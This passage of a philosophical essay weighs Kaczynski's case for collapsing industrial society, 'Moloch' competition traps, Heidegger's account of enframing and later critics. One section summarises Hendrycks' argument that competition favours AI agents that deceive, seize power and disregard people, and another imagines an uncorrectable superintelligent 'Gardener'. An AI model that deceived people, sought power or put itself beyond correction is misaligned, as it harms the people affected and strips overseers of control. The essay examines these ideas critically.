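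His better argument is that selection also favors whoever is best at escaping the penalty. If customers punish companies that damage the environment, the companies that prosper may be the ones that hide the damage, hire good public-relations firms or persuade people that their jobs depend on it. In the example, the reckless kingdom could spend some of its extra harvest on bribing inspectors. This is a good reason to expect enforcement to need constant repair, but it does not show that the enforcers must lose. The 2011 essay gives a parallel from finance. During a property boom, a savings association that invests heavily in real estate can offer higher interest than a cautious rival and take its depositors, but it goes broke when prices fall. Bank regulators exist partly to prevent this, and they have done it well in some periods and badly in others.

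### Why he thinks a unified world would fail too

Kaczynski gives three reasons why peace would not last even if one power defeated all the others or they all made a binding agreement.

One reason is that the world would still be complex and tightly coupled. Engineers can build barriers into a chemical plant to stop a fault in one part from spreading, but doing this for the whole world would require a detailed plan for its political and economic development. In an earlier chapter of *Anti-Tech Revolution*, Kaczynski argues that no such plan can succeed, because no society can predict its own behavior over any long period. Another reason is that groups put their quarrels aside only while they face a common enemy. He quotes Benjamin Franklin's remark that once a party has gained its general point, its members pursue their separate interests and the party divides. Finally, new rivals would keep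 arising, and those that lasted would be the ones best at avoiding notice or suppression. His examples include drug cartels, terrorist networks, new corporations, and armies that come to dominate the governments that created them.

These are reasons to expect trouble in a unified world, but the trouble need not be fatal. Secure countries split into factions, but in many of them the factions compete in elections instead of fighting civil wars. Police forces have never eliminated organized crime, yet most states have not fallen to it. Kaczynski has to show that some challenger will grow powerful enough to restart destructive competition worldwide, and he has little evidence for that.

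Kaczynski considers the objection that the cells of an animal's body cooperate without any outside threat, except in cancer, so the world might be organized equally well. He replies that evolution produced this cooperation through millions of trials. Every lineage alive today has survived selection over both short and long spans of generations, and each generation usually contained millions of individuals. Contenders for global power number in the dozens or perhaps hundreds, and the failure of one could bring down the rest, so the trials would end after a few errors. This is a convincing reason not to expect natural selection to produce a peaceful world by itself. But people can foresee a disaster that has never happened and change the rules in advance. Whether they can do this well enough depends on whether his claim about prediction is right, and that claim also causes difficulties for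 his own forecast.

### The same reasoning in writing on AI

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2014) calls this kind of competition a *multipolar trap* in *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay widely read among people who worry about AI. People compete for one thing, and somebody finds that he can get more of it by sacrificing something else they all value. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, and the rest drop out. In the end everyone has about the same relative position as before, but all are worse off. Alexander took the name Moloch, an ancient god, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. In an extract reprinted in *Notes From Moloch*, he explains that nobody believes in the demon, and that picturing the system as an agent makes it easier to see that it is not one.

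One of Alexander's examples is like the forest story, but about fishermen. In Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, the fishermen would all gain from using filters but don't, because they cannot punish those who refuse. Mowshowitz thinks that people who despair over such stories assume something close to perfect competition, and he notes that real kingdoms do not reliably expand to their breaking point. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, another reply, suggests that much of the pessimism disappears if people are 95 percent selfish instead of 100 percent. A few people willing to punish cheats at a loss to themselves can keep an agreement going.

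Alexander differs most from Kaczynski in his remedy. He considers an authoritarian society closed to competition but concludes that it would probably lose to less restrained foreign rivals. He hopes instead for a "Gardener", a superintelligent AI that serves human values and is strong enough to end the competition. Kaczynski's objections to a unified world would also apply here, because the Gardener would have to keep its own parts from competing and suppress every new challenger indefinitely. A defender can answer that the Gardener might be far more capable than any challenger. But then nobody could correct it if its makers had given it the wrong values, the outcome that people worried about misalignment fear most.

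In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety applies the Darwinian argument to AI systems themselves. He argues that natural selection operates on any systems that compete and vary, and that it usually favors those that are selfish toward other species. He expects competing companies and armed forces to adopt AI agents that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power, and the agents that last may be those with little regard for people. This selfishness, like Kaczynski's "competition", requires no intention. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, counts an AI as selfish if it automates a task and leaves many people jobless, even if it has no concept of a human being.

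Kaczynski says governments and companies now look after many people who are of no use to them, partly because the useful majority would bitterly resent seeing the old and disabled abandoned. He also predicts that this protection will disappear once machines leave nobody useful. The machines would only need to make better technical decisions than people, even if they could not understand art or hold a conversation.

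Hendrycks starts from similar premises and concludes that people should design the motivations of AI agents carefully, constrain what the agents can do and build institutions that encourage cooperation. Each of these measures changes which systems succeed, as the penalty does in the forest. They are more likely to work with AI than with wild animals, because developers, customers and governments still choose which systems to copy and run. This resembles breeding, and breeders can select against aggression if they can recognize it and do not profit from it.

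### The argument for hastening collapse

Even if collapse is coming, Kaczynski needs a separate argument for causing it. His manifesto, as printed in The Washington Post (1995), sets two tasks: to increase the strain on industrial society and to spread an ideology that would keep people from rebuilding it (166, 181). He concedes that if the breakdown is sudden "many people will die", because the world can no longer feed itself without advanced technology (167). He offers three justifications. First, he argues that revolutionaries could succeed only if the system were already in such trouble that it would probably break down anyway, and that an earlier collapse may do less harm because the breakdown will be worse the larger the system grows (167). Second, he holds that freedom and dignity matter more than a long life or the avoidance of pain (168). Third, he says it is not certain that the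 system's survival would cause less suffering than its breakdown (169). He concludes that it would be better to get rid of the system and "take the consequences" (179).

Kaczynski denies that technological progress is inevitable (180) and takes the French and Russian revolutions as his model (181). He answers the objection that these revolutions failed by saying that they failed only to create the new societies they had promised. They succeeded in destroying the old ones, which is all he wants to do (182). But these revolutions destroyed a form of government. Both countries went on to industrialize, the Soviet Union rapidly, so neither revolution is a precedent for ending industry.

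Kaczynski gives no estimate of the deaths. World population was about one billion around 1800, before industry had spread far, and is about eight billion now. If farming without industry could again support roughly a billion people, a sudden collapse would kill about seven billion, around a hundred times the death toll of the Second World War. The toll could be lower because survivors would know about germs and have better crop varieties than farmers had in 1800, or higher because few of them would have the skills, tools or draft animals of that time. Kaczynski's own third proposition implies a very high toll, since people have come to depend on industrial society to survive.

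He also mentions a gradual breakdown in which the population shrinks mainly through fewer births. If women had one child each on average, every generation would be about half the size of the one before, and the fall from eight billion people to one billion would take three generations, or roughly a century. Fertilizer plants, tractors and trucks would have to keep running for much of that time to feed everyone. Keeping them running is incompatible with a revolution whose single overriding aim is to eliminate modern technology (206), and Kaczynski calls it naive to expect that technology to be phased out in an orderly way (167).

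The claim that an earlier collapse saves lives depends on how likely the later one is. Suppose that a collapse now would kill seven billion people, and that a collapse later in the century, with ten billion alive, would kill nine billion. If the later collapse has probability *p*, waiting would lead to 9*p* billion deaths on average. Causing a collapse now saves lives only if *p* is greater than 7/9, or about 78 percent. Counting the decades of life that people would enjoy in the meantime would raise this threshold. The threshold would be lower if the later collapse killed everyone, especially for those who count future generations. Kaczynski writes only of "a good chance" that the system would fail by itself (167).

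The appeal to freedom does not justify imposing these deaths either. People who value freedom above a long life may risk their own lives for it, but the manifesto attributes this preference only to "many of us" (168), and a revolution would impose the same risk on everyone else. Kaczynski also complains that in modern society a few people make decisions that bind millions, yet a small group of revolutionaries who ended industrial society would be making the most far-reaching decision of that kind in history.

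### Moen's critique and what a defender can answer

The philosopher Ole Martin Moen has examined the ethics behind this argument most closely. He begins with the benefits that Kaczynski leaves out. Average life expectancy at birth has more than doubled worldwide since the late eighteenth century, thanks to technologies such as vaccines, sewers, antibiotics, chlorinated water and artificial fertilizer. Moen suspects that Kaczynski omits these gains because they hardly count under Kaczynski's ethical assumptions.

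The evidence is how Kaczynski compares similar misfortunes. He grants that "primitive man" was powerless against disease but says that he could accept the risk stoically, because disease is part of the nature of things and nobody's fault (69). Moen asks why people in industrial society could not be as stoical about their troubles. Kaczynski worries that power plants may fail, but not that the rains once failed, and he objects to control by bureaucracies but not to control by tribes. He admits that the law lets people go and live in the wild, as he did himself, but says this opportunity has no value because society grants it. Moen concludes that industrial society cannot be judged favorably on these terms.

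There is some reason to treat imposed harms as worse than natural ones. Most people resent a harm that somebody imposes on them more than an equal harm from the weather, and being locked indoors is worse than being snowed in for the same time. But the difference is limited, and natural harms still matter. Before industry, close to half of all children died before they grew up, which was a serious harm even if their parents could be stoical about it.

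Kaczynski allows only two outcomes if technology continues: human extinction or a managed existence like that in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Moen objects that Kaczynski gives no argument for excluding good futures, in which people live longer and suffer less. Kaczynski also insists that no society can accurately predict its own behavior for long, which is hard to reconcile with such a confident forecast. Moen adds that the revolution would have to shut down industry in every country, because any country that kept its technology would gain an advantage over the rest. The revolutionaries would use technology to win and then have to give up the power it brought them, and someone as cynical about human organizations as Kaczynski has little reason to expect that they would.

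Moen is a little unfair about the missing argument, since the theory of self-propagating systems is an argument for the first of these outcomes. The theory also helps a defender answer Moen's closing challenge, which asks Kaczynski's admirers either to justify his unusual values or to reach his conclusion from more ordinary ones. If industrial society will kill everyone, someone with ordinary values can prefer a terrible collapse that some people survive. As for prediction, a defender can say that we can foresee a general result without the details, as we can expect a drunk driver to crash without knowing at which bend. Kaczynski also thought that the world economy was so interconnected that a breakdown in one major country would spread to the others.

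These answers depend on the theory, which counts against revolution as much as against reform. After a collapse, small groups would again compete, and by Kaczynski's second proposition those that recovered useful technology first would overpower those that held back. He saw the danger that people might rebuild industry within a few years (165). He also allowed that it might return in 500 or 1,000 years, and left that problem to the people living then (212). Kaczynski had rejected reforms because their effects would not last, but even a successful revolution might kill billions of people and only delay the return of industrial society.

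Someone who expects advanced AI to kill everyone has a stronger reason than Kaczynski had to think that continuing is fatal. But that person would still need to explain why stopping a technology that depends on a few kinds of specialized factories and data centers requires ending farming machinery, medicine and electricity. The only adequate explanation would be that nobody can stop AI separately, which is again the premise about enforcement. Moen accepts that technological competition resembles an arms race and that people cannot foresee all its effects. He thinks these problems call for research on existential risk, stronger institutions and closer international cooperation, as the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Julian Savulescu have proposed.

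### Anti-Tech Resistance

Some of Kaczynski's readers have taken up his aim without his methods. Anti-Tech Resistance, founded in France in 2022, draws on both *Technological Slavery* and *Anti-Tech Revolution* and calls for destroying the technological system and returning to pre-industrial technology. It describes itself as an above-ground movement and is known only for legal activism, such as workshops, debates and protests. The group said in a press release, *European Cyber Week* (2024), that it had forced the cancellation of a session at an event in Rennes where companies and public agencies were promoting AI for security. Left-wing and environmental groups in France have attacked the movement as reactionary.

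Its example shows that people can hold the revolutionary aim without using violence. Kaczynski himself wrote that the revolution "may or may not involve physical violence" (193). But most of the deaths in his plan would come from losing industrial farming, medicine and transport, so they would happen even if industry ended peacefully.

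## Heidegger's account of what is dangerous in technology

Kaczynski thought determined people could destroy the technological system. Heidegger thought technology's enemies and promoters make the same mistake of treating it as a collection of devices and methods. In the title essay of *The Question Concerning Technology and Other Essays* (Heidegger, 1977), the standard English translation, he says that people remain unfree whether they affirm or deny technology, and that the worst error is to think it neutral. He sees the danger in a way of viewing the world that he considers older than the machines.

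### Why "a means to an end" is not enough

Heidegger accepts as correct the definition most people would give of technology, that it is a means to an end and something human beings do. This fits a radar station or a jet aircraft as well as a Black Forest sawmill. But a definition can be correct, he says, without showing what matters most about a thing. Calling a marriage a contract with tax consequences, for example, is accurate but leaves out most of what the couple care about. He objects that the common definition of technology settles in advance what the problem can be. If technology is only a tool, then the only question is how well people handle it, and they respond to every alarm by trying to control it more firmly.

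He then asks what a means is. A means brings something about, so it is a kind of cause, and philosophers since Aristotle have listed four causes. Heidegger's example is a silver chalice for a religious rite. Its causes are the silver, the shape of a chalice, the rite it is meant for, and the silversmith. Modern people think of the silversmith as the real cause, since he produces the chalice as an effect. According to Heidegger, the Greeks thought all four share responsibility for the chalice being there, ready for use. The silversmith considers the material, the shape and the rite together and lets the chalice appear.

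Heidegger calls this *bringing forth* (in Greek, *poiesis*). It also happens in nature, as when a blossom opens, though the blossom opens by itself and the chalice needs a craftsman. In both cases something hidden comes into view. He therefore describes technology as a way of *revealing*, meaning a way in which things appear to people as one thing or another. A wood appears to a timber merchant as cubic meters of lumber and to a child as a place to hide, and both are right, though each misses what the other sees.

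Much of this argument rests on what Greek words once meant, and a word's history cannot show what technology is now. But the point about revealing does not depend on those meanings, because people who work with certain equipment for certain purposes come to notice some features of things and overlook others.

### Challenging, standing-reserve and enframing

Heidegger thinks modern technology also reveals things, but by *challenging* them. It demands that nature supply energy that people can extract and store. An old windmill turns when the wind blows and stores nothing. A mining company sees a district as a coal deposit and stockpiles the coal until someone wants the heat. The peasant entrusted seed to the soil and watched over its growth, but farming is now a mechanized food industry that seeks the highest yield at the lowest cost.

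Heidegger's best-known example is a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine. An old wooden bridge joined the banks for centuries and left the river as it was. The plant uses the river's pressure to turn turbines, which drive machines that generate current for a long-distance network. The power station has made the river a supplier of water power. Heidegger contrasts this Rhine with "The Rhine", a hymn by the poet Friedrich Hölderlin (1770–1843). He expects the objection that the Rhine is still a river in a landscape, and answers that perhaps it is, but only as a sight that the vacation industry has ordered for its tour groups.

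Heidegger says that things treated this way become *standing-reserve*, stock kept ready for use. An airliner on a runway looks like an independent object, yet every part of it is there to be ready for takeoff. An object stands over against the person who looks at it and may surprise or resist him, whereas stock lacks this independence and any unit can replace another.

*Enframing* (*Gestell*) is Heidegger's name for the way of seeing that turns everything into standing-reserve. The German word ordinarily means a frame or rack, such as a bookrack. Heidegger uses it for something like a summons that gathers people into ordering the world as stock. It is not a machine, and nobody decided on it. His example is a forester who measures felled timber and walks the same forest path as his grandfather did. Whether he knows it or not, the forester now takes his orders from the lumber industry. The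 industry needs cellulose for paper, the paper goes to newspapers and magazines, and these shape public opinion until it too is available on demand. The forester belongs to this chain as much as the trees do. Heidegger sees people treated the same way in talk of "human resources" and of a clinic's supply of patients.

In *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI* (2025), the philosopher Iain Thomson discusses the 2023 strike by the Writers' Guild, which represents American film and television writers. He says that the economy increasingly treats people as "fungible resources", meaning interchangeable ones, and that even an illusory hope of replacing expensive writers with machines can shrink their profession. He also imagines readers asking an AI system trained on the writers they like for a story in the combined style of four novelists. The novels are standing-reserve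 in Heidegger's sense, because a company stores them and delivers them in whatever mixture a customer requests. The novelists supply the text, which puts them in the forester's position. Thomson expected machine prose to stay well below the best human writing, but if machines wrote better, a studio would have even more reason to regard its writers as one input among others.

Thomson also explains where Heidegger thought this way of seeing came from. In the seventeenth century, philosophers such as Descartes divided the world into thinking subjects and the objects they face, and people set out to master the objects. Later they tried to master themselves too, and the person became one more thing to improve and use. Heidegger found the theory behind this second step in Friedrich Nietzsche, whom he read as holding that everything consists of forces striving against one another, with no goal except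 more force. If nothing has a purpose of its own, people can only use it efficiently. Thomson calls the result the "optimization imperative", the drive to get the most for the least.

### Why the danger is not accidents or weapons

Heidegger thinks the real harm has already begun, because enframing "drives out every other possibility of revealing". Although he first gave these lectures four years after the bombing of Hiroshima, he says the threat does not come "in the first instance" from lethal machines.

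Part of this harm is in how people see themselves. Those who encounter only stock, and whose only task is to manage it, come close to seeing themselves as stock too. Yet they also feel like lords of the earth, because everything around them looks like something they made. Heidegger says elsewhere in the essay that human beings never become *mere* standing-reserve, since they also do the ordering. This is compatible with the danger he describes if the danger lies in what people take themselves to be. For example, a manager who thinks of her own sleep and friendships as inputs to her performance has begun to treat herself as a resource, even though she has not become one.

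Enframing is also dangerous because it hides the fact that it is only one way of seeing. A timber merchant who knows that a poet sees the forest differently can still try to see what the poet sees. If he believes that a forest is simply timber and the rest is sentiment, he has no reason to try, even if everything he says about the timber is true. Heidegger makes the same point about theologians who think of God as the first cause in a chain of causes. They may reason correctly, but they lose the holiness and mystery that made God matter to believers.

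Thomson describes the worst outcome as a double forgetting. People could become so satisfied with optimizing their lives that they lost the ability to find any other meaning in things, and then forgot that they had lost anything, so nobody would complain. Kaczynski similarly feared that an elite would alter people until they were as contented as domestic animals. But he thought such people would have lost their freedom, while Heidegger thought they would have lost an ability to perceive.

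People who fear that AI will kill everyone may find these priorities strange. Thomson partly agrees, conceding in a footnote that symptoms can kill a patient while the doctors are still looking for the cause. He thinks Heidegger gave too little attention to the symptoms.

### The saving power

Heidegger did not think the situation hopeless. He liked to quote two lines by Hölderlin, and he built an argument on them: "But where danger is, grows / The saving power also." To save something, he says, is to bring it back to what it properly is, which is more than rescuing it from ruin. Nobody invented or chose enframing. People find themselves already seeing the world as stock. Anyone who notices this learns that the way things appear is not simply a human product, and that human beings are nonetheless needed if things are to appear at all. Heidegger thinks the highest human task is to watch over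 this appearing. People who recognize the danger therefore recover the role that it threatens.

In Thomson's comparison, many people relate to technology as fish relate to water, which they hardly notice because they live in it. The water has a current, and a swimmer who notices the current discovers that she is in water and that there are other directions to swim.

In *The Turning*, another of the 1949 lectures, Heidegger goes further, saying that the danger, once it shows itself *as* the danger, is the saving power. He expects the world to appear differently, but he does not expect technology to disappear or people to defeat it. He thinks people will get over enframing somewhat as a person gets over grief. A widow who has gotten over her grief has not undone her husband's death, but it no longer governs how she sees everything else.

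Heidegger leaves unclear, among other things, what people contribute to this change. He says that it cannot happen without them, but also that it will come suddenly and that nothing will cause it. He wants people to ask how they must think before they ask what they should do. In the earlier essay, he adds that they can foster the saving power "here and now and in little things", and that art might help, though no one can tell whether it will. The rest of his advice is to use devices without depending on them inwardly, and to wait.

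It is also unclear how anyone would recognize the change. If technology survives it, the Rhine plant may keep running, and Heidegger does not explain what its engineers would do differently. He says that nobody knows when or how the turning will come, and that knowing this would even be ruinous. *The Turning* closes mostly with questions, including whether we will see "the lightning-flash of Being in the essence of technology".

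The word "Being" makes much of Heidegger's account hard to understand. He writes that Being conceals itself and puts its own truth out of mind, which makes it sound like a hidden person with plans, but he denies that it is an entity of any kind. His translator, William Lovitt, explains it as the ongoing manner in which everything comes to appear to human beings. On that reading, Heidegger is making the more modest claim that the way the world appears to people has changed before and may change again, and that nobody can plan the change. This is plausible, since nobody planned the decline of belief in witchcraft or the modern love of mountain scenery. But it is no reason to think that the next change will be for the better.

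Thomson offers a less mysterious interpretation. He compares the turning to a *gestalt switch*, the sudden shift in which someone who saw a duck in a drawing sees a rabbit instead, though the drawing hasn't changed. Similarly, someone who sees things as raw material without any meaning of their own may suddenly see that those things have more meaning than anyone could exhaust. Thomson draws on Heidegger's remark in the 1960s that enframing is like a photographic negative of this richer way of seeing. He also holds that the new understanding began to arrive more than two centuries ago in Hölderlin's work, and later in Van Gogh's. Thomson's interpretation gives readers something to look for in their own experience, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody knows when or how the turning will happen.

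Heidegger also dismisses attempts to describe the age in terms of decline, catastrophe or destruction, because he thinks they are themselves technological behavior that treats history as something to calculate. This objection would apply to any estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. It also seems to apply to Heidegger's own account of a decline from the Greeks, who let things appear, to moderns, who order them as stock. He would say he is not calculating. But people who have to decide whether to build a dangerous system need some estimate of what it will do, and he offers them no other way to get one.

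### Does he treat all technology as one thing?

The philosophers Andrew Feenberg and Don Ihde accuse Heidegger of *essentialism*, the mistake of assigning one fixed nature to things that differ in ways that matter. Feenberg, in *Questioning Technology* (1999), complains that Heidegger's argument is too abstract to distinguish electricity from atom bombs. Ihde makes a similar complaint in *Heidegger's Technologies* (2010), and thinks Heidegger romanticizes older tools. Both would rather study particular designs and what people do with them. One of Feenberg's examples is Minitel, a network whose terminals the French telephone authority began distributing to households in the early 1980s for looking up information. Users turned it into a way to message one another. If Heidegger's theory counts both versions of the network as equally enframing, it misses what the users achieved.

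The history of the Rhine supports Feenberg and Ihde. Dams and pollution had wiped out the river's salmon by the middle of the twentieth century. After a chemical fire near Basel poisoned the river in 1986, the countries along it agreed to bring the salmon back, and fish passes now let some of them swim around the dams at Iffezheim and Gambsheim. A dam with a fish pass still generates electricity, but its builders have treated the river as more than a supply of water power. A Heideggerian can reply that counting and managing salmon is another kind of ordering. Even so, a dam with a fish pass is very different from one without, both for the salmon and for anyone who cares about the river.

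Heidegger himself gave the worst example of this failure to distinguish. In the 1949 version of his lecture, he said that mechanized agriculture was in essence the same as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers, a comparison he removed before publishing the essay. Any theory on which the two share an essence has a concept of essence that leaves out the most important difference between them.

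Thomson replies that critics misunderstand the word "essence". Since Plato, philosophers have generally used it for what all things of a kind permanently have in common, such as whatever makes all trees trees. Heidegger expressly rejects this meaning for technology, saying that a steam turbine and a radio transmitter are not two examples of enframing. He wants readers to hear *Wesen*, the German word for essence, as a verb, so that how a state "essences" means how it runs, develops and decays. Thomson concludes that the essence of technology is the way technological things tend to show up for people in the present age. On this reading, the essence of technology has a history and can change.

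This is a good answer to the charge that Heidegger believed in a timeless essence. But Feenberg could accept it and still ask which dam to build. A defender might draw a standard from the theory and judge a design by whether it lets people see what they are dealing with as more than stock. By that standard, a hospital system that shows the doctor only a patient's risk score is worse than one that also shows the patient's own account of the illness. Thomson believes that even a camera or a word processor can help people bring out meaning they would otherwise have missed, so he has reason to accept such a standard. Heidegger did not work one out, and his remark that nobody can directly counter the danger probably discouraged readers from trying.

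### Can anyone test the account?

Other critics object, as a sociologist did to Ellul, that nothing could count against the theory. Heidegger considers the objection that physics cannot have served the essence of technology, because modern physics began in the seventeenth century and powered machinery spread only in the later eighteenth. He answers that this is correct as chronology but misses the truth, because the essence was already at work in physics, though hidden. His reply about the tour group is similar. He takes people's continued enjoyment of the Rhine as further evidence that they see stock, though it might seem to show that they still see a river. He does not consider someone who walks along the bank alone because she likes the water.

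Heidegger's claim that only modern technology orders the world as stock can be compared with the historical record. The Greek writer Xenophon reports that Nicias, an Athenian general of the fifth century BC, rented out a thousand slaves to work in the silver mines. He charged one obol, a small coin, per man per day, and the renter had to replace any who were lost. These men were treated as interchangeable units kept available for use, and they dug the metal for things like Heidegger's chalice. His defenders can reasonably answer that Greeks also saw the world in other ways, and that enframing begins only when ordering crowds out the rest. But this makes the difference between ancient and modern technology one of degree. They would then have to show that other ways of seeing have less room now than in Athens, although they plainly have more for the descendants of slaves.

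The best defense of Heidegger's account is that he was describing experience, not offering a scientific hypothesis. He belonged to *phenomenology*, the branch of philosophy that tries to describe how things appear to us, and a reader can check such a description only against her own experience. If she recognizes herself in the forester, or notices that she calls a walk in the woods "recovery time", she has learned something from the description, even if Heidegger was wrong about the Greeks.

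But Thomson also predicts that, although people can fix many technological problems directly, the underlying way of seeing will probably keep producing new ones until people respond to it. This is a causal claim, so it needs empirical evidence. Governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons without first changing how anyone understood nature. New problems have followed, but rivalry between states and ignorance of side effects would explain many of them equally well.

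## Heidegger's advice: use technology without being ruled by it, and wait

If nobody can plan the change Heidegger hoped for, what should people do in the meantime? He gave his plainest answer in the Memorial Address, a speech he delivered on October 30, 1955, in his home town of Messkirch, to mark the 175th birthday of the local composer Conradin Kreutzer. *Discourse on Thinking* (1966) contains the speech and a more difficult dialogue based on notes from 1944–45.

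### Two kinds of thinking

Heidegger told his neighbors that people were fleeing from thinking. He expected them to object that people had never planned and researched so much. He agreed, but called this *calculative thinking*, in which people start from given conditions and work out how to make them serve a purpose. It need not involve numbers. A family looking for the cheapest week to go on vacation is calculating, and so is a government comparing energy policies. *Meditative thinking* is asking what the things that occupy us mean. The same family might ask why they need to get away so badly. Heidegger thought people need both kinds, and that anyone can learn meditative thinking, though it takes practice and, like a farmer's crop, cannot be hurried.

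His main example was atomic energy. That July, eighteen Nobel Prize winners meeting at Lake Constance had declared science a road to a happier life. Heidegger complained that they never asked what had led people to treat nature as "a gigantic gasoline station". He also quoted the American chemist Stanley, who expected that chemists would soon be able to synthesize and alter living matter at will. Heidegger said that a hydrogen bomb explosion meant little compared with this attack on human nature. His greatest fear, as in his account of enframing, was that calculation would drive out every other kind of thinking.

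Heidegger thought that technical advance "can never be stopped", and that no commission of statesmen and scientists or conference of business leaders can "brake or direct the progress of history in the atomic age". His only real argument was that human beings did not make the forces of technology, so those forces have outgrown people's power to decide. This is an odd claim about reactors, which people design, license and pay for. It makes more sense as a claim about enframing, a way of seeing that no committee adopted or can repeal. But people may be able to close a power station even if they cannot change that way of seeing, and Germany closed its last nuclear plants in 2023. Heidegger also overestimated atomic energy, which he expected to secure the world's energy needs permanently within the foreseeable future. It now supplies roughly a tenth of the world's electricity.

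### Saying yes and no to devices

Heidegger thought people could use devices and still keep so free of them "that we may let go of them any time". He considered it foolish to attack technology blindly, because everyone depends on it, but he thought people could refuse to let it dominate them. He called this attitude *releasement toward things*. The German word for releasement, *Gelassenheit*, ordinarily means composure, and medieval mystics such as Meister Eckhart (c. 1260–1328) used it for letting the world go and giving oneself to God. Heidegger paired releasement with *openness to the mystery*, which means staying alert to the possibility that technology has a meaning nobody has yet understood.

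For example, a phone's owner says yes to it when she uses it for maps and calls, and no when she leaves it in another room during dinner and doesn't think about it. Someone who deletes every app in disgust and reinstalls them a week later has also said no, but she is still not free of the phone.

The advice works less well for technologies that an individual cannot avoid. As in Kaczynski's example of the car, a commuter with perfect inner freedom may still have to drive to work. She also cannot opt out of the AI system that her bank uses to decide on her loan. Heidegger also says we can use devices "as they ought to be used", but he doesn't explain how to determine the right use.

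### Why he recommends waiting

In the dialogue, "Conversation on a Country Path about Thinking", a scientist, a scholar and a teacher talk while walking at nightfall. The teacher says he wants "non-willing", which sounds self-defeating because he seems to be willing not to will. The speakers therefore distinguish deliberately giving up willing from a state that has nothing to do with the will, and they hope the first will prepare them for the second. They do not think anyone can produce releasement in himself. When the scientist asks what he is to do, the teacher replies, "We are to do nothing; but wait", which the scholar calls poor consolation.

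Someone waiting for a train or a test result already has an idea of what should come and compares whatever arrives with it. Heidegger calls this ordinary kind of waiting *awaiting*. In the waiting he recommends, "we leave open what we are waiting for". His reason is that any description we gave now of a new way of seeing would use the terms of our present one. Similarly, a person who doesn't yet enjoy a kind of music can't specify what she will come to hear in it, but she can keep listening.

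Heidegger places releasement "beyond the distinction between activity and passivity". People are active when they carry out their own will, and passive when they give in to events or to somebody else's will. Releasement lies outside the will, so neither description fits it. The scientist insists that it does not mean "weakly allowing things to slide and drift along", and the speakers later attribute steadfastness and even a kind of resolve to it. Perhaps the nearest everyday case is listening to a friend in trouble. The listener is not carrying out a plan, and she stops listening if she starts rehearsing her reply, but listening still takes effort and she can do it badly.

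Heidegger thought that even Eckhart's releasement stayed within the domain of the will, because Eckhart gave up his own will in favor of God's. The philosopher Reiner Schürmann brings the two closer together. In *Heidegger and the Mystical Tradition*, from the early 1970s, he points out that Eckhart finally gives up seeking even God and lives "without why", like the rose in a later poem that flowers because it flowers. Schürmann reads both thinkers as holding that people have to change how they live before they can understand releasement. This counts against the common picture of releasement as an opinion that someone can hold without living differently. It also makes the idea hard to criticize, since a defender can always reply that the critic has not yet let go.

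The comparison with listening is also limited, because a friend in trouble is present and speaking, while Heidegger cannot say what those who wait will hear, or when. His advice to wait is therefore little help to someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years.

### The *Spiegel* interview

On September 23, 1966, Heidegger gave an interview to the German newsmagazine *Der Spiegel* on condition that it appear only after his death. The magazine published it on May 31, 1976, five days after he died. The journalists asked whether individuals or philosophers could still influence events. Heidegger answered that no merely human thought or effort could directly change the state of the world, and said, "Only a god can still save us." People could only prepare themselves, he said, through thinking and poetry, for the god's appearance or absence.

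He said little about what he meant by a god. In his view, people could not think the god into being and could at most awaken a readiness to expect him. This fits awkwardly with the dialogue's warning against awaiting anything, although he left open whether the god would come.

Heidegger was equally uncertain about his own influence. He said that a thinker might have to keep silent so that others did not trivialize his thought within a year, and that the thought might take three hundred years to have an effect. He denied that this meant sitting idle, because he regarded thinking as a form of action. When the journalists objected that politicians, citizens and reporters constantly have to make decisions and hope for at least indirect help from a philosopher, Heidegger confirmed that he could not help. He said the questions were so difficult that preaching in public and handing out moral grades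 would go against the task of thinking.

Such candor has some value, just as a doctor who admits she has no cure is more useful than one who sells a false remedy. But a good doctor would still warn her patients against treatments that will make them worse. Heidegger gave no such warning when he considered which political system suited the technological age. He said only that he had no answer and was not convinced that it was democracy.

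### Dreyfus and Borgmann on how to live with devices

Some of Heidegger's readers have tried to turn releasement into a way of life. Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017), an American philosopher known for his criticism of early AI research, focused on Heidegger's aim of a "free relationship" to technology. *Heidegger on gaining a free relation to technology* (Dreyfus, 1997) begins from Heidegger's remark that pushing on blindly with technology is the same as rebelling helplessly against it. In both cases, technology determines a person's priorities.

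Dreyfus compares a styrofoam cup with a painted Japanese teacup. The styrofoam cup keeps a drink hot and is then thrown away. The teacup may keep a drink hot less well, but people look after it and use it in a ceremony. He thought Japan showed that a country can use the latest electronics while keeping much older practices, so devices need not bring enframing with them. He took the god in Heidegger's remark to be something that gives a whole culture a new sense of what matters, as a temple did for the Greeks, and he suggested that the 1969 Woodstock music festival had almost been one. A new sense of what matters can be terrible, and Dreyfus conceded that Heidegger had mistaken Nazism for such a god.

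Dreyfus and Spinosa add, in *Further Reflections on Heidegger, Technology, and the Everyday*, that people can have a positive relation to technology only as long as they keep the skills for "disclosing other kinds of local worlds". A choir, a workshop and a family kitchen are local worlds, because each brings out different things and a different side of the people in it. Unlike most of Heidegger's advice, this is a condition people can check. For example, a programmer who used to sing or cook can find out whether she still can.

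Albert Borgmann (1937–2023), a German-born philosopher who taught for five decades in Montana, examined technology in daily life more closely than Heidegger did. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Albert Borgmann (1937-2023)*, he credited Heidegger with showing him the problem, but he rejected determinism and believed that people could reform technology individually and together. His central idea is the *device*, which delivers a product while hiding how it works. People once had to learn to build a fire and keep it burning, but now they turn up a thermostat, and a new furnace could replace the old one without their noticing. They gain comfort but lose a skill and a reason to gather in one room.

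Borgmann wanted to protect *focal practices*, activities that demand skill and attention and connect people with one another and their surroundings. His model was Heidegger's description of a wine jug. *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984) describes someone in a country household going down to the cellar at noon, drawing a wine whose vintage he knows well, and pouring it thoughtfully at the table. Borgmann did not want to give up sanitation or medicine for this. He distinguished bad burdens, such as dying of cholera, from good ones, such as the effort of cooking for friends. *The Moral Complexion of Consumption* recommends accepting effortless consumption in some areas and making room for focal practices in others.

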